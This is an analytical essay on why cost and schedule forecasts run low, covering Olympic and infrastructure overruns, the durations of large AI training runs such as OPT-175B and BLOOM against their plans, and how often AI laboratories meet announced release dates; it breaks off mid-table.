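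The same thing can happen inside one organisation, with no contract at stake. If managers compare ten proposed projects and approve the one that looks like the best value for money, they will tend to approve one whose costs somebody has underestimated. Decision researchers call this the optimizer's curse. The chosen project may still be the best of the ten, but the managers should expect it to turn out less well than planned.

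Selection also complicates any comparison of AI developers. A new developer that raises money has often persuaded investors to prefer its plan to others, and the plans that failed to attract money leave no training run to examine. An established company chooses among its own teams' proposals, so its approved plans have also been selected. Whether investors or established companies select more strictly is an empirical question.

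### Eternal beginners

Few organisations have less experience of their task than Olympic hosts. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite average cost overruns of 252% for the Summer Games and 135% for the Winter Games, and report that no host had overestimated the cost. *Regression to the Tail* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Lunn, 2021) puts the average overrun for Games since 1960 at 172% after adjusting for inflation, which means the Games cost about 2.7 times their original budgets on average.

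Flyvbjerg and his co-authors blame this partly on "Eternal Beginner Syndrome". The Games move to a new city each time, so the people in charge have usually never organised them before. Even a city that hosts again generally does so decades later, with different staff. Olympic hosts therefore have less chance to learn from their mistakes than a company that builds one power station after another.

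The explanation is plausible, but the Olympic record isn't enough to test it, because nearly every host is a beginner and there is no group of experienced hosts for comparison. The hosts also share other problems, and Flyvbjerg and his co-authors list inexperience as only one of six causes of overruns. For instance, the opening date is fixed, so a host that falls behind has to spend more instead of finishing later. Hosts also plan many years ahead and can hardly back out once they have won the Games. An experienced organiser might overrun badly under the same conditions.

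*Cost and Revenue Overruns of the Olympic Games 2000–2018* (Preuss, Andreff and Weitzmann, 2019) disputes the size of the overruns. It objects to comparing early bid budgets with final accounts that cover different items. A city may decide after winning the Games to build a larger stadium or a new railway line, and part of the extra cost then comes from the change of plan rather than from forecasting error. This objection doesn't settle how much of the remaining error is due to inexperience.

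### New technology and unfinished plans

*Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) examined 44 chemical and other process plants for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It separates two things that often go together in a first project. A pioneer plant uses technology that nobody has yet proved at commercial scale.

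Estimates fell further short of the final cost when more of the plant relied on unproven technology, and also when the planners had settled less of the project before estimating. The researchers called this second factor project definition, which includes how well the planners know the site and how much of the engineering they have done. A company could therefore estimate far too low for a plant with a familiar process if it had not yet examined the site, and could be more accurate on a novel plant if it waited until the engineering was well advanced.

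Newcomers may be especially likely to base their estimates on a poorly defined plan, because they don't yet know which details will drive the cost. Doing more engineering before estimating can reduce the resulting error, even if the organisation has never built such a plant. Errors from unproven technology are harder to reduce, because some problems appear only when the plant runs.

The RAND study measured how new the technology was, not how new the organisation was to the work. An experienced chemical company can build a pioneer plant and a newly founded one can buy a standard design, so the results are better evidence about first-of-a-kind projects than about first-time builders.

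### The date of the estimate

Large projects usually have several official estimates, and the overrun depends heavily on which one a researcher uses. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite a Norwegian report by Welde (2014) on 31 large road projects, which compares the final costs with two of them:

| Estimate used as the baseline | Average overrun | Largest overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Budget when the project started up | 0% | 37% |
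| Early estimate, when parliament was deciding whether to go ahead | 53% | 137% |

Both rows cover the same roads and final costs. The start-up budgets had no bias, while the early estimates were much too low. Planners had added most of the cost growth to the budgets before the projects began.

Road building is also routine work in Norway. Anda and colleagues used records of 279 projects by the country's public roads administration from 1996 to 2006 alone. If early estimates can be this low in such a familiar field, inexperience can't fully explain low early estimates elsewhere.

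An estimate may rise between the first proposal and the start of work because engineers learn more about the route and the ground, or because politicians ask for an extra tunnel or a wider road. The planners may also have known that the first figure was too low.

### When the estimate is low on purpose

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen treat a rise of this kind as a possible sign of deception, but not proof. They describe the 1994 Winter Olympics in Lillehammer as a case with strong incentives to estimate low. The county stood to receive most of the benefits and pay little of the cost, and it could add items after submitting the application. It estimated the cost at around €100 million, and the Norwegian parliament guaranteed €180 million after the responsible minister promised that the guarantee would never be needed. The Games cost close to €1 billion and lost at least €500 million.

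That doesn't establish that the county's planners lied, since they may have believed their estimate, perhaps because they wanted the Games. In one small survey that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite, 66% of information technology professionals said they had lied in connection with predictions of cost or time. In another small survey, deliberate distortion seemed rare, but respondents thought managers commonly insisted on estimates that were too low without explaining how the work could go faster. Some researchers argue that deception is the main cause of low estimates in large projects, but Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen find this poorly documented, at least for estimates of time.

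If planners give low estimates deliberately, more experience may not raise them. A planner who wants a project approved can quote a low figure while knowing what the work will cost, and experience may even teach the planner how low a figure others will believe. AI laboratories can have a similar incentive to promise early dates to investors and customers. The incentive may be stronger for a newcomer, which has no record to reassure them with, but an established laboratory also has reason to promise early dates if it wants to keep customers from leaving for a rival.

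## How did first large training runs compare with their plans?

Few teams have published both a plan for their first large training run and a full account of how it went. The best-documented newcomer, the BigScience collaboration, trained its BLOOM model in 2022 and finished slightly ahead of plan. Meta's OPT-175B is known for its delays, but the usual figure for its overrun compares the run's duration with an ideal time that other researchers calculated afterwards. For most later projects, either the original forecast or the final duration is missing. There is too little public evidence to settle whether newcomers' forecasts are too low, though it includes useful detail about what slowed them down.

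### Meta's OPT-175B

Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, between November 2021 and January 2022 on Nvidia A100 chips in Microsoft's cloud. The company had many capable engineers but had not trained a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) of this size before. It later released a 114-page logbook in which on-call engineers recorded problems as they happened.

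Duan and colleagues put the ideal time for Meta's training run at about 25 days and the actual time at about 57, or 2.3 times as long. They conclude that handling failures wasted 56% of the total. But they calculated the 25 days from the speed the chips reached during the run, which nobody could have known in advance, so it can't be treated as Meta's forecast.

The 25-day figure is probably too low as well. *OPT 175B*, a page of notes on the model, gives the total compute as 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP and the speed as 147 teraFLOP/s per chip. At that speed, the run needed about 33 days on 1,024 chips or 34 days on 992 (accounts differ on the number of chips). The 25-day figure seems to come from the standard rule, which gives only 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP for 175 billion parameters and OPT's 300 billion tokens.

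The rule doesn't count repeated calculations. To save memory, engineers often have the chips discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, which adds about a third to the arithmetic. If the 147 teraFLOP/s figure includes this recalculation but the total doesn't, dividing the total by that figure underestimates the training time.

The actual duration is also slightly uncertain. The notes give 63 calendar days, from 5 November to 6 January, while Susan Zhang, one of the model's developers, gives 56 days of training. The notes do not explain the one-week difference. The run therefore took between 1.6 and 1.9 times its ideal, uninterrupted time of 33 or 34 days.

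The closest thing to a plan for OPT is in *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes that draws on the logbook. It reports that the team had 1,024 GPUs for three months. That was generous for a run that needed 33 days without interruptions, although the team also had to fit its experiments into the same period. The main run alone took less than three months, but whether the whole effort fit within the three months depends on when they began. OPT is therefore good evidence that a first run at a new scale can lose a lot of time, but not that Meta expected to lose less.

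Hardware failures caused much of the delay. Over two months, they forced engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and replace more than 100 machines. A bug in the code that splits the model's layers across chips also ruined some of the early tuning runs. The team abandoned a full-scale run that was going badly and started a new series with different settings. Settings that had worked for small models did not always work for the large one, and the team had no time to test many alternatives.

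The team noted in the logbook that idle machines cost $2,500 an hour, or $60,000 a day. At that rate, the extra 22 to 30 days cost between $1.3 million and $1.8 million. This may be too low, because if the new series started on 5 November, neither duration includes the run the team had already abandoned.

### BLOOM

BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, started training a model of almost the same size two months after OPT finished. Engineers from the AI company Hugging Face did much of the work. The collaboration had never completed a run on this scale.

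BigScience had a fixed amount of machine time and had to find a model that would fit it, whereas most planners choose a model first and then estimate how long it will take to train. According to *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022), the collaboration had 18 weeks on a part of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, that contained 416 A100 chips. It kept 32 as spares, which left 384 chips for 126 days, or 1,161,216 GPU-hours.

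The planners assumed that each chip would do 100 teraFLOP/s of useful work. They equated this with about 150 teraFLOP/s when including the repeated arithmetic that seems to have caused confusion over OPT. The 100 teraFLOP/s assumption gave a budget of 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which they cut to 3.9 × 10²³ to allow for downtime and a slow start. They called this a margin of about 10%, though by their own figures it was closer to 7%. They then settled on 176 billion parameters and between 300 and 400 billion tokens.

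BLOOM's final training run lasted 117 days, from 11 March to 6 July 2022, according to Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model*. *BLOOM* (2022), the collaboration's paper on the model, gives the GPU-hours.

| BLOOM's final run | Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 126 days | 117 days |
| GPU-hours, without spare chips | 1,161,216 | 1,082,990 |
| Training tokens | 300 to 400 billion | about 350 billion |
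| Useful compute in FLOP | 3.9 × 10²³ | about 3.7 × 10²³ |
| Average useful speed per chip, including downtime | 93 teraFLOP/s | about 95 teraFLOP/s |

The overrun ratio is 0.93 for both time and GPU-hours. On its own, this is weak evidence that the forecast was accurate, because BigScience could choose how many tokens to train on. The last row divides useful compute by total GPU-hours. This is a better test because the result doesn't depend on when the team stopped. By this measure, the plan was right to within a few per cent.

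While the model was still training, BigScience (2022) announced on its project page that the run would take three to four months, depending on speed and unexpected events. It took 117 days, towards the top of that range. This public forecast makes it less likely that hindsight improved the plan in the planning paper, which came out in October 2022, three months after the run ended.

Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* explains that the team expected downtime and chose the model's size accordingly. One or two chips failed in a typical week. Engineers moved the work to spare machines while the supercomputer's staff replaced the faulty parts. The run saved a checkpoint every three hours, so a crash erased about an hour and a half of progress on average. Several other problems, including a software deadlock and a full disk, stopped the run for five to ten hours each.

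In a test before BLOOM's training run, the chosen design took 105 seconds per step. At about 4.2 million tokens a step, 350 billion tokens would have taken roughly 101 days without interruptions. The actual run took about 1.15 times as long. OPT's comparable ratio is at least 1.6, and OPT used between 23% and 43% more GPU-hours than BLOOM while training on fewer tokens. Both teams were new to models of this size and used the same type of chip, but Meta's cluster for OPT had more than twice as many chips, and a fault in one chip can hold up all the rest.

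BigScience also had a lot of help from engineers at Microsoft and Nvidia, who had developed the main training software and whose teams had already trained a model with 530 billion parameters. They advised BigScience before and during the run, and Microsoft's developers spent weeks on the project. BLOOM therefore shows that an organisation without its own track record can make a good forecast, at least when its planners can consult people who have one.

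The BLOOM team had also spent several months trying to train an earlier model with 104 billion parameters, an attempt Hugging Face calls "a complete failure". The chips stored numbers in a 16-bit format that can't represent values above about 65,000, and training kept breaking down. For BLOOM, the team switched to a format with a much larger range, and the main run went surprisingly smoothly.

The ratio of 0.93 includes none of this. It also excludes the two months before the start, which Hugging Face describes as the hardest part of the project. The team got access to the new chips only at the last moment, and some faults appeared only when it ran the software on all 48 machines at once. BLOOM's 117 days would therefore be a very misleading guide to how long another organisation's project would take.

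### Barcelona's 40-billion-parameter model

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's Salamandra models have 2, 7 and 40 billion parameters. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) gives an effective training time of 36 days for the smallest and 49 days for the middle one. The largest was still training, and the team estimated it would take around 215 days in total.

The team's estimated training time looks very long. Training a model with 40.4 billion parameters on 9 trillion tokens takes about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With 2,048 H100s at 40% utilisation, the run would take about 31 days, roughly a seventh of the team's estimate.

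But the team often had far fewer than 2,048 chips. It was sharing a supercomputer, MareNostrum 5, with other users, and the 40-billion-parameter run had to switch between 512 and 2,048 chips depending on demand. With 512 chips, 40% utilisation would mean 125 days. The two smaller models had also managed much less than 40%. If their chips had the standard H100's peak speed, the 2-billion-parameter model averaged about 22% of it and the 7-billion-parameter one about 28%. Those percentages give the following times for the large model:

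| Share of peak speed achieved | With 2,048 chips | With 512 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31 days | 125 days |
| 28%, as for the 7-billion-parameter model | 45 days | 178 days |
| 22%, as for the 2-billion-parameter model | 57 days | 227 days |

An estimate of 215 days therefore fits the team's own record if the team expected to have about 512 chips for most of the run. A planner who assumed the full allocation and a good published utilisation figure would have been wrong by a factor of seven, mostly from assuming that all the chips would be available.

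It is harder to say how accurate the estimate was. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *ALIA, Europe's first public, open and multilingual AI infrastructure* reported that the model, by then called ALIA-40B, had trained for more than eight months on 6.9 trillion tokens. AIwire (2025) carried the same text on 24 January. Eight months is about 243 days, and the model had trained on only about three-quarters of its data by then. At the same average pace, the whole run would have taken around 330 days, or 1.5 times the estimate.

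The 215 days probably measure effective training time, while the eight months seem to be calendar time, so it would be a mistake to treat 1.5 as an overrun ratio. The technical report describes the smaller models' durations as effective training time and adds that hardware failures made the real time slightly longer. If the 215-day estimate dates from early 2025, as the report does, more than 215 calendar days had already passed when the team made it, so the team almost certainly didn't mean calendar days.

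The plan also changed. In January 2025, Barcelona Supercomputing Center was aiming for up to 9.2 trillion tokens, and its *ALIA-40b Model Card* lists 9.37 trillion for the finished base model. Partway through training, the team replaced one of its main sources of web text. The centre's *ALIA 40b instruct 2606* reports that the team later continued training the base model on additional data. The end of the run therefore depends on which version counts as the planned model.

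The causes of delays are clearer than their length. *Training an LLM from scratch* (Falcão, 2025) describes developing the training code before the supercomputer was ready, with nowhere to test it. The machine was still new when training began, so it had faulty chips and frequent maintenance. After it opened to other users, every job that crashed had to rejoin the queue and wait for enough free chips.

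The team ran trials in advance to find the fastest settings, but it stopped each one as soon as the time per step stabilised. Such trials measure utilisation but provide almost no information about queues or crashes.

### Runs with no plan to compare

Several other projects have published the outcome of a run without including a forecast made beforehand. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 65-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens, after the project had trained a series of much smaller models. The run had two serious loss spikes, in which the model's prediction error suddenly jumped. Each time, the team let training continue for a few steps so that researchers could study what happened, then went back to an earlier checkpoint and trained again from there. These restarts must have added time, but the paper gives no planned duration, so it is unclear whether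 the team had allowed for them.

Shanghai AI Laboratory lost less time when training a 123-billion-parameter model than when training a 104-billion-parameter model a month earlier, because engineers had improved the software, saved checkpoints more often and made jobs save their progress before stopping. This shows that the laboratory got better at training, but not necessarily at forecasting.

A Swiss project, described in *Apertus* (2025), almost exactly matches the earlier hypothetical example. The developers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, and they describe 4,096 chips as a realistic cluster size. The main run used around 6 million GPU-hours, which would take 61 days on that cluster. They warn that this is an underestimate because it excludes failures, downtime and the poor performance of the early weeks.

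The developers would expect to need about 90 days, or 8.8 million GPU-hours, to repeat the run with everything already set up. That is 47% more GPU-hours than the main run's recorded total. The 90 days also exceeds even the 75 days in the less favourable column of the invented example. The estimate assumes a working system from the first day, so a newcomer would have to add the time needed to reach that point.

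The engineers who trained Trinity Large, a model released by the American company Arcee, had similar trouble with a new cluster. According to *Trinity Large & torchtitan* (2026), a talk about the project, they were the first users of unstable machines, had limited time, and worked with a codebase they hadn't written. One routine software upgrade reduced training speed by 10%. The run eventually succeeded, and the speakers remember the work as pleasant.

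Barcelona and Trinity were both late, and both were the first to use their clusters. Being first is certainly a risk to the schedule, and perhaps a bigger one than having an inexperienced team. BLOOM also ran on new hardware, but its planners had allowed enough time for the faults.

### Why are abandoned runs missing?

Developers usually write technical reports about models they release, so they have little reason to publish one about a failed run. A company may also prefer to keep a failure from its investors and rivals. When a team tries again and succeeds, it tends to report only the successful attempt.

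Common disclosure standards don't correct this. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) examines what developers reveal about training, using criteria that cover the compute, duration and hardware of the final run. A developer can meet these criteria without disclosing how long it had expected the run to take or how many attempts it made. The criteria also allow the duration to be rounded to one significant figure, so runs of 55 and 64 days could both be reported as 60. If the plan was 50 days, rounding would hide the difference between a 10% overrun and a 28% overrun.

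Some researchers say that their compute totals are incomplete. *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026), a paper on models of the human brain's fine structure, reports 315,973 accelerator-hours of training and notes that this excludes attempts the team later replaced.

*Pythia* (2023) is a rare case in which the developers counted all the compute they used, including discarded runs. They trained two sets of models, each needing 136,070 GPU-hours, and then had to train both sets again. The total was 544,280 GPU-hours, twice what the published models needed. Experienced organisations also discard runs. EleutherAI, which developed Pythia, had already trained a larger model than any of these, and Hugging Face had already worked on BLOOM when it restarted a later run after a trillion tokens, according to *The Smol Training Playbook*.

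*Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (2019) reports that about 31% of jobs on a shared cluster either failed or were stopped by their users, and that these jobs used around 55% of all GPU time. Some of this time was not wasted, because users often asked for more training than they needed and stopped a job once the model was good enough. The jobs were also far smaller than those needed to train a modern language model, so the percentages may not apply to training one.

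Leaving out abandoned runs most likely makes forecasts look more accurate than they were, for two reasons. The first is that when a team tries again, the time it spent on the abandoned run isn't counted. If a team plans 40 days, gives up after 20 and then succeeds in 44, the final run has an overrun ratio of 1.1, but the team has spent 64 days, or 1.6 times its plan.

The other flaw is that the average leaves out teams that never finish. For example, six of ten newcomers might take 1.2 times as long as planned and two might take twice as long, while the last two run out of money on runs that would have taken three times as long. The average ratio of actual to planned time would be 1.4 for the eight finished runs, but 1.72 if all ten had finished. The averages in Buehler and colleagues' thesis study have the same flaw.

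A run can also be incomplete without being abandoned. *SHARE* (2026), about language models for the humanities and social sciences, came out when the team had completed 15% of its planned training. The team had trained the larger model, with 14 billion parameters, using two small, successive grants of computer time on different machines. Without a third grant, the team may publish the model it has, and the record will show no overrun.

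Some missing runs would shift the average in the opposite direction. A team may stop early because the model is already good enough or a better method has appeared, and neither means it underestimated the work. Uneventful runs that finish on time may also go unreported, since there is less to tell. These cases seem unlikely to outweigh the teams that ran out of time or money, but nobody has counted either group.

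The effect on a comparison between newcomers and established laboratories is even less certain, because both groups' results may look too good. A newcomer with enough money for only one attempt may disappear after a failure, which would leave only the successful newcomers in the comparison. An established laboratory can pay for another attempt after a failure, and its published ratio for the final run would then leave out the failed one.

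### The available ratios

The table separates forecasts from ideal times calculated after the run. An ideal time assumes no interruptions and either the speed the chips actually reached or a measured test speed. Nearly every run will take longer than its ideal time, so a ratio above 1 in those rows measures lost time rather than optimism. BLOOM appears in both groups, with a ratio of 0.93 against its plan and about 1.15 against its ideal time.

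Beam's ideal time of 13 days assumes that training ran at its steady speed throughout. The Olmo 3 team had previous experience with large models, and its run's ratio was higher than BLOOM's but lower than Beam's and OPT's. With so few runs on such different clusters, this ordering is weak evidence about the effect of experience.

| Run | Baseline | When someone calculated it | Outcome | Actual ÷ baseline | Main reasons |
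|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 126 days | Before training | 117 days | 0.93 | Margin for downtime, spare chips, model chosen to fit |
| BLOOM | 3 to 4 months | During training | 117 days | 0.96 to 1.27 | As above |
| Salamandra 40B | 215 days, probably effective time | During training | More than 8 months for about three-quarters of the tokens | No valid ratio | Shared and new cluster, queues, changes to the data |
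| BLOOM | About 101 days | Afterwards, from a test speed | 117 days | About 1.15 | Chip failures, software faults |
| Olmo 3 32B, experienced team | 32,500 GPU-days | Afterwards | 40,700 GPU-days | 1.25 | Time not spent at the quoted speed |
| Beam | About 13 days | Afterwards | 21.9 days | About 1.6 | Interruptions, slow recovery after restarts |
| OPT-175B | 33 to 34 days | Afterwards | 56 to 63 days | 1.6 to 1.9 | Hardware failures, restarts with new settings |

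## Do new laboratories miss announced dates more often than established ones?

On the public record, new laboratories miss announced dates more often than established ones, but the record is too small and lopsided to conclude that inexperience is the cause. Nearly all the newcomers' dated promises come from one company, Elon Musk's xAI, which has missed most of them. OpenAI and Google did better on the few dates they gave, partly because they tended to announce a model only when it was nearly ready.

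A release date covers more than an engineering plan for a single training run. It includes the chips, the training, the testing and the decision that the model is good enough to sell. The company also chooses how precise to be, and a vague promise, such as releasing a model within "months", is hard to break.

A list of missed dates can't show how often laboratories are late, because it leaves out the launches that happened on schedule. *8 reasons all is not well in GenAI land* (Buntz, 2025), for example, describes delays at Meta, xAI, Apple and Amazon. A fair comparison of new and established laboratories has to start with the dates they announced and check whether each one was met.

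### xAI's data centres

xAI had never built a large data centre when it began converting a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee, in spring 2024. Musk promised a working cluster of 100,000 H100 chips by late summer, according to gentic.news, which puts the normal time for such a project at 18 to 36 months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres by satellite, dates the start of construction to 24 April and the 100,000 chips to 2 September, 131 days later. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) put the construction time at 122 days. On either count, the newcomer met a date that looked wildly optimistic.

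Its forecasts for Colossus 2, a second and much larger site, were worse. In January 2026, Musk announced that the site was running as the first gigawatt-scale AI cluster and would reach 1.5 gigawatts by April (Komersant, *Musk's company is the first in the world*). But Epoch AI found only enough cooling for about 350 megawatts, roughly a third of the gigawatt Musk had announced, and expected the site to reach one gigawatt in May (3DTested, 2026).

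xAI almost certainly missed the April target too. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, had 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity in total at the end of September, according to Teslarati's *Google wants more of SpaceX, reveals Elon Musk*. The first Memphis site accounts for about 0.34 of that. This leaves less than 1.4 gigawatts for everything else, five months after Colossus 2 alone should have reached 1.5. The figures may not all count power in the same way, since some include cooling and others only the chips, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain.

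By early November, Colossus 2 had the computing power of about 1.11 million H100s. That made it the largest AI data centre in the world by Epoch AI's count, according to the Russian news report *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026). xAI missed its own forecast date, but it was probably building faster than anyone else. A missed date is therefore poor evidence that a company is slow or bad at the work.

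xAI's forecasts for the two sites also didn't improve with experience. They were accurate for the first data centre it built and too optimistic for the second, though the second was several times larger.

The schedule for OpenAI's main site, in Abilene, Texas, has slipped as well. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* moved the expected start of the last two buildings from July to November. Both dates are Epoch AI's own estimates, so the change doesn't show whether OpenAI missed a date it had announced. Latitude Media reports that Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and OpenAI's partners don't share their construction timelines.

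Sightline Climate, a data company, estimated in February 2026 that up to half of the projects due that year in the wider data centre industry could be late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Up to 11 gigawatts of the planned capacity showed no sign of construction, and building usually takes 12 to 18 months. SemiAnalysis, an analyst firm, replied that Sightline's sample leaned heavily towards speculative projects by inexperienced developers, which were the most likely to be late anyway.

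If SemiAnalysis is right, new developers miss more construction dates. But a speculative project may also lack a customer or a power connection, and its developer may have announced a date in the hope of securing both. Experienced developers also miss dates. Latitude Media reports that QTS, a large data centre company, had announced nearly five gigawatts since January 2024, and that about a quarter of this capacity was promised for the end of 2025 but was still under construction after that date.

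### Grok's release dates

VOI's *XAI Failed To Launch AI Grok 3 Model On Time* reports that Musk said in July 2024 that xAI would release Grok 3, the next version of its language model, by the end of the year. A month later he said only that it would "hopefully" arrive in 2024 "if we're lucky", according to a TechCrunch article copied by steamdeveloper.pages.dev (2025). xAI launched it in mid-February 2025, about seven weeks late, so the wait from July was about 1.3 times as long as Musk had first said. A date that depends on luck is closer to a best case than to a real expectation, so this miss is weak evidence of the planning fallacy.

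xAI had led people to expect Grok 3.5 in early May 2025. Buntz reports that it was still "too rough around the edges" in the middle of the month and needed another week or so. xAI never released a model under that name and moved on to Grok 4 that summer.

The forecasts for Grok 5 have slipped furthest:

| When xAI or Musk gave the forecast | Expected release | Longest wait this implied |
|---|---|---|
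| 7 August 2025 | Before the end of 2025 | 5 months |
| November 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | 4½ months |
| Spring 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | 3 months |
| Summer 2026 | Before the end of 2026 | 5 to 6 months |
| 10 November 2026 | Two or three months later | 3 months |

The first two forecasts come from IBTimes UK's *Grok 5 Leak Reveals an AI So Large* (2026). The next two are less certain because they come from Overchat (2026) and CometAPI, companies that sell access to AI models. The last comes from IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026), which quotes Musk's prediction that Grok 5 should surpass Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within that time.

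The expected release was never more than about six months away, and over 15 months the wait hardly shrank. The first forecast put the release 146 days away. By 6 December 2026, 486 days had passed without a release, so the overrun ratio was at least 3.3.

xAI has done better with some of the smaller versions it released in the meantime. It launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), after pushing the date back earlier that week to make the model more efficient. On 2 September, Musk said Grok 4.7 would come out in ten days, as Basenor's *Grok's Roadmap* (2026) reports. Twelve days later he was comparing its abilities with those of an Anthropic model, which suggests it was at least close to release.

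Grok 4.8 kept less closely to its schedule. In mid-September, Musk expected it to finish training within the week, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). On 10 November, the main training was complete but reinforcement learning was still under way. Musk planned a limited release that week, followed by one or two weeks of refinement. On 6 December, Schock wrote in *Grok 4.8* (2026) that this window had passed and that xAI had given no new date.

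### Reflection, India and the Netherlands

Other newcomers have given fewer dates that outsiders can check. Reflection, whose founders previously worked at Google DeepMind, unveiled Beam on 5 October 2026. The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America's Most Powerful Open-Weight AI* calls the launch "a long time coming", because the company had existed since 2024 and raised $2 billion in 2025. But neither that article nor The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026) gives an earlier target date, so the long wait doesn't show that Beam was late.

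India's government programme, the IndiaAI Mission, shows that a launch can go ahead on a fixed date even if the models aren't finished. Sarvam AI, which received the programme's first funding in April 2025, presented models with up to 105 billion parameters at a summit in New Delhi on 18 February 2026. At the same event, the publicly funded BharatGen consortium showed an "early build" of a 17-billion-parameter model, according to Mint's *Indian foundational models debut; next stop AI Mission 2.0*. Organisers don't move a summit because a training run is late, so a team that is behind has to show less. The programme has since launched more models, including Chariot-1 in November 2026 (IANS, *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission*, 2026).

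Sarvam has since made a forecast that will be easier to judge. In August 2026, its chief executive said that the company would complete a model with more than a trillion parameters within six months, by February 2027, using 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Financial Express' *Sarvam plans trillion-parameter AI model in 6 months*. The model would be roughly ten times the size of Sarvam's largest so far, so the company is inexperienced at that scale.

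The Dutch project GPT-NL began in late 2023 with €13.5 million of public money. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) reports that the first five organisations started using a test version in late February 2026, and that a commercial launch was due in the second half of 2026.

GPT-NL's developers also limited what they had to deliver. According to IO+'s *GPT-NL opens up* (2026), they concentrated on a few professional uses, such as summarising and simplifying documents, and aimed to match earlier popular models instead of the best current ones. A modest goal makes a date easier to keep. BLOOM's date was also easier to keep because BigScience chose a model to fit its computer time.

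### The established laboratories

On 12 February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that GPT-4.5 was weeks away and GPT-5 months away. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February. In April, Altman changed the plan to release two other models before GPT-5, partly because combining everything in GPT-5 was proving harder than expected. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. Both releases fit Altman's original timeline, but GPT-5 still fit after the change of plan because he had said only that it was "months" away.

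OpenAI looks less punctual when measured against earlier internal expectations. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that OpenAI's partner Microsoft had expected GPT-5, then codenamed Orion, around the middle of that year, and that at least two large training runs had given disappointing results. Altman said in his February post that Orion would be released as GPT-4.5. The model was on time as GPT-4.5, but it came out about eight months after Microsoft had expected Orion.

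Google announced its first Gemini models on 6 December 2023 and said the largest, Gemini Ultra, would follow early in 2024 after further safety checks. It launched Ultra on 8 February. Google had already trained the model and published its test results when it gave the date, so most of the uncertainty about training was over.

Anthropic broke a firmer promise, to release Claude 3.5 Opus by the end of 2024, and later removed the model from its documentation. According to the copied TechCrunch article, one report suggested that Anthropic had finished training the model but decided that releasing it didn't make economic sense. If so, the forecast of the training time could have been accurate.

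Meta never announced a release date for Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with about two trillion parameters. Buntz, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Meta planned to release it in April 2025, then postponed it to June and then to "fall or later" because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Meta previewed the model in April, while it was still training. A year later, Meta still hadn't released it (Williams, 2026, *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*).

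Meta then spent billions of dollars on a new AI team, whose first big model was also delayed. The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado* reports that the company moved the release from mid-March 2026 to May at the earliest, after the model did worse than rivals' models in internal tests. On 8 April, Meta released a model called Muse Spark. If Muse Spark was Avocado, it came out about three weeks after the original date but well before the revised one, so Meta may have overcorrected when it revised the date.

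### How large is the difference?

Ten of these promises were public, specific enough to check and due by early December 2026:

| Company | Promise | First date given | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 100,000 chips in Memphis | Late summer 2024 | 2 September 2024 | Met |
| xAI | Grok 3 | End of 2024 | Mid-February 2025 | 7 weeks late |
| xAI | Grok 3.5 | Early May 2025 | Never released | Missed |
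| xAI | Grok 5 | End of 2025 | Not out by 6 December 2026 | Over 11 months late |
| xAI | 1.5 gigawatts at Colossus 2 | April 2026 | Probably not reached by the end of September | At least 5 months late |
| xAI | Grok 4.8 | Late November 2026 | Not out by 6 December | Missed |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | "Weeks" from 12 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | Met |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | "Months" from 12 February 2025 | 7 August 2025 | Met |
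| Google | Gemini Ultra | Early 2024 | 8 February 2024 | Met |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Opus | End of 2024 | Never released | Missed |

xAI met one date out of six, and the established laboratories met three out of four. If the four successes had fallen at random among the ten promises, the established laboratories would have got at least three of them about 12% of the time. Researchers wouldn't usually rule out chance on that basis.

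The gap shrinks if the count includes dates known only from memos and leaks. These add two Meta models, both late, and Grok 4.5, which launched within days of its planned date. If Grok 4.5 counts as on time, xAI met two of its seven dates and the established laboratories met three of six. Chance alone would then produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time.

Even these percentages make the comparison look stronger than it is, because they treat every promise as independent. Musk personally made most of xAI's six promises, so they may show how he forecasts rather than how new laboratories do. One public forecast from each of 20 new laboratories would be much better evidence than 20 from xAI.

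Outsiders also get different information about the two groups. Musk announces dates on X, where anyone can check them later, whereas Behemoth's delays became public only because people told a newspaper about them. If an established laboratory never announces a date, it can't publicly miss one, even if its model is late.

### Why did the dates slip?

Only some of the delays are related to forecasting compute or training time. The table groups the delays by their apparent main cause, though several have more than one cause.

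| Main cause | Newcomers | Established laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Chips or power late | Colossus 2 | Abilene, by Epoch AI's estimates |
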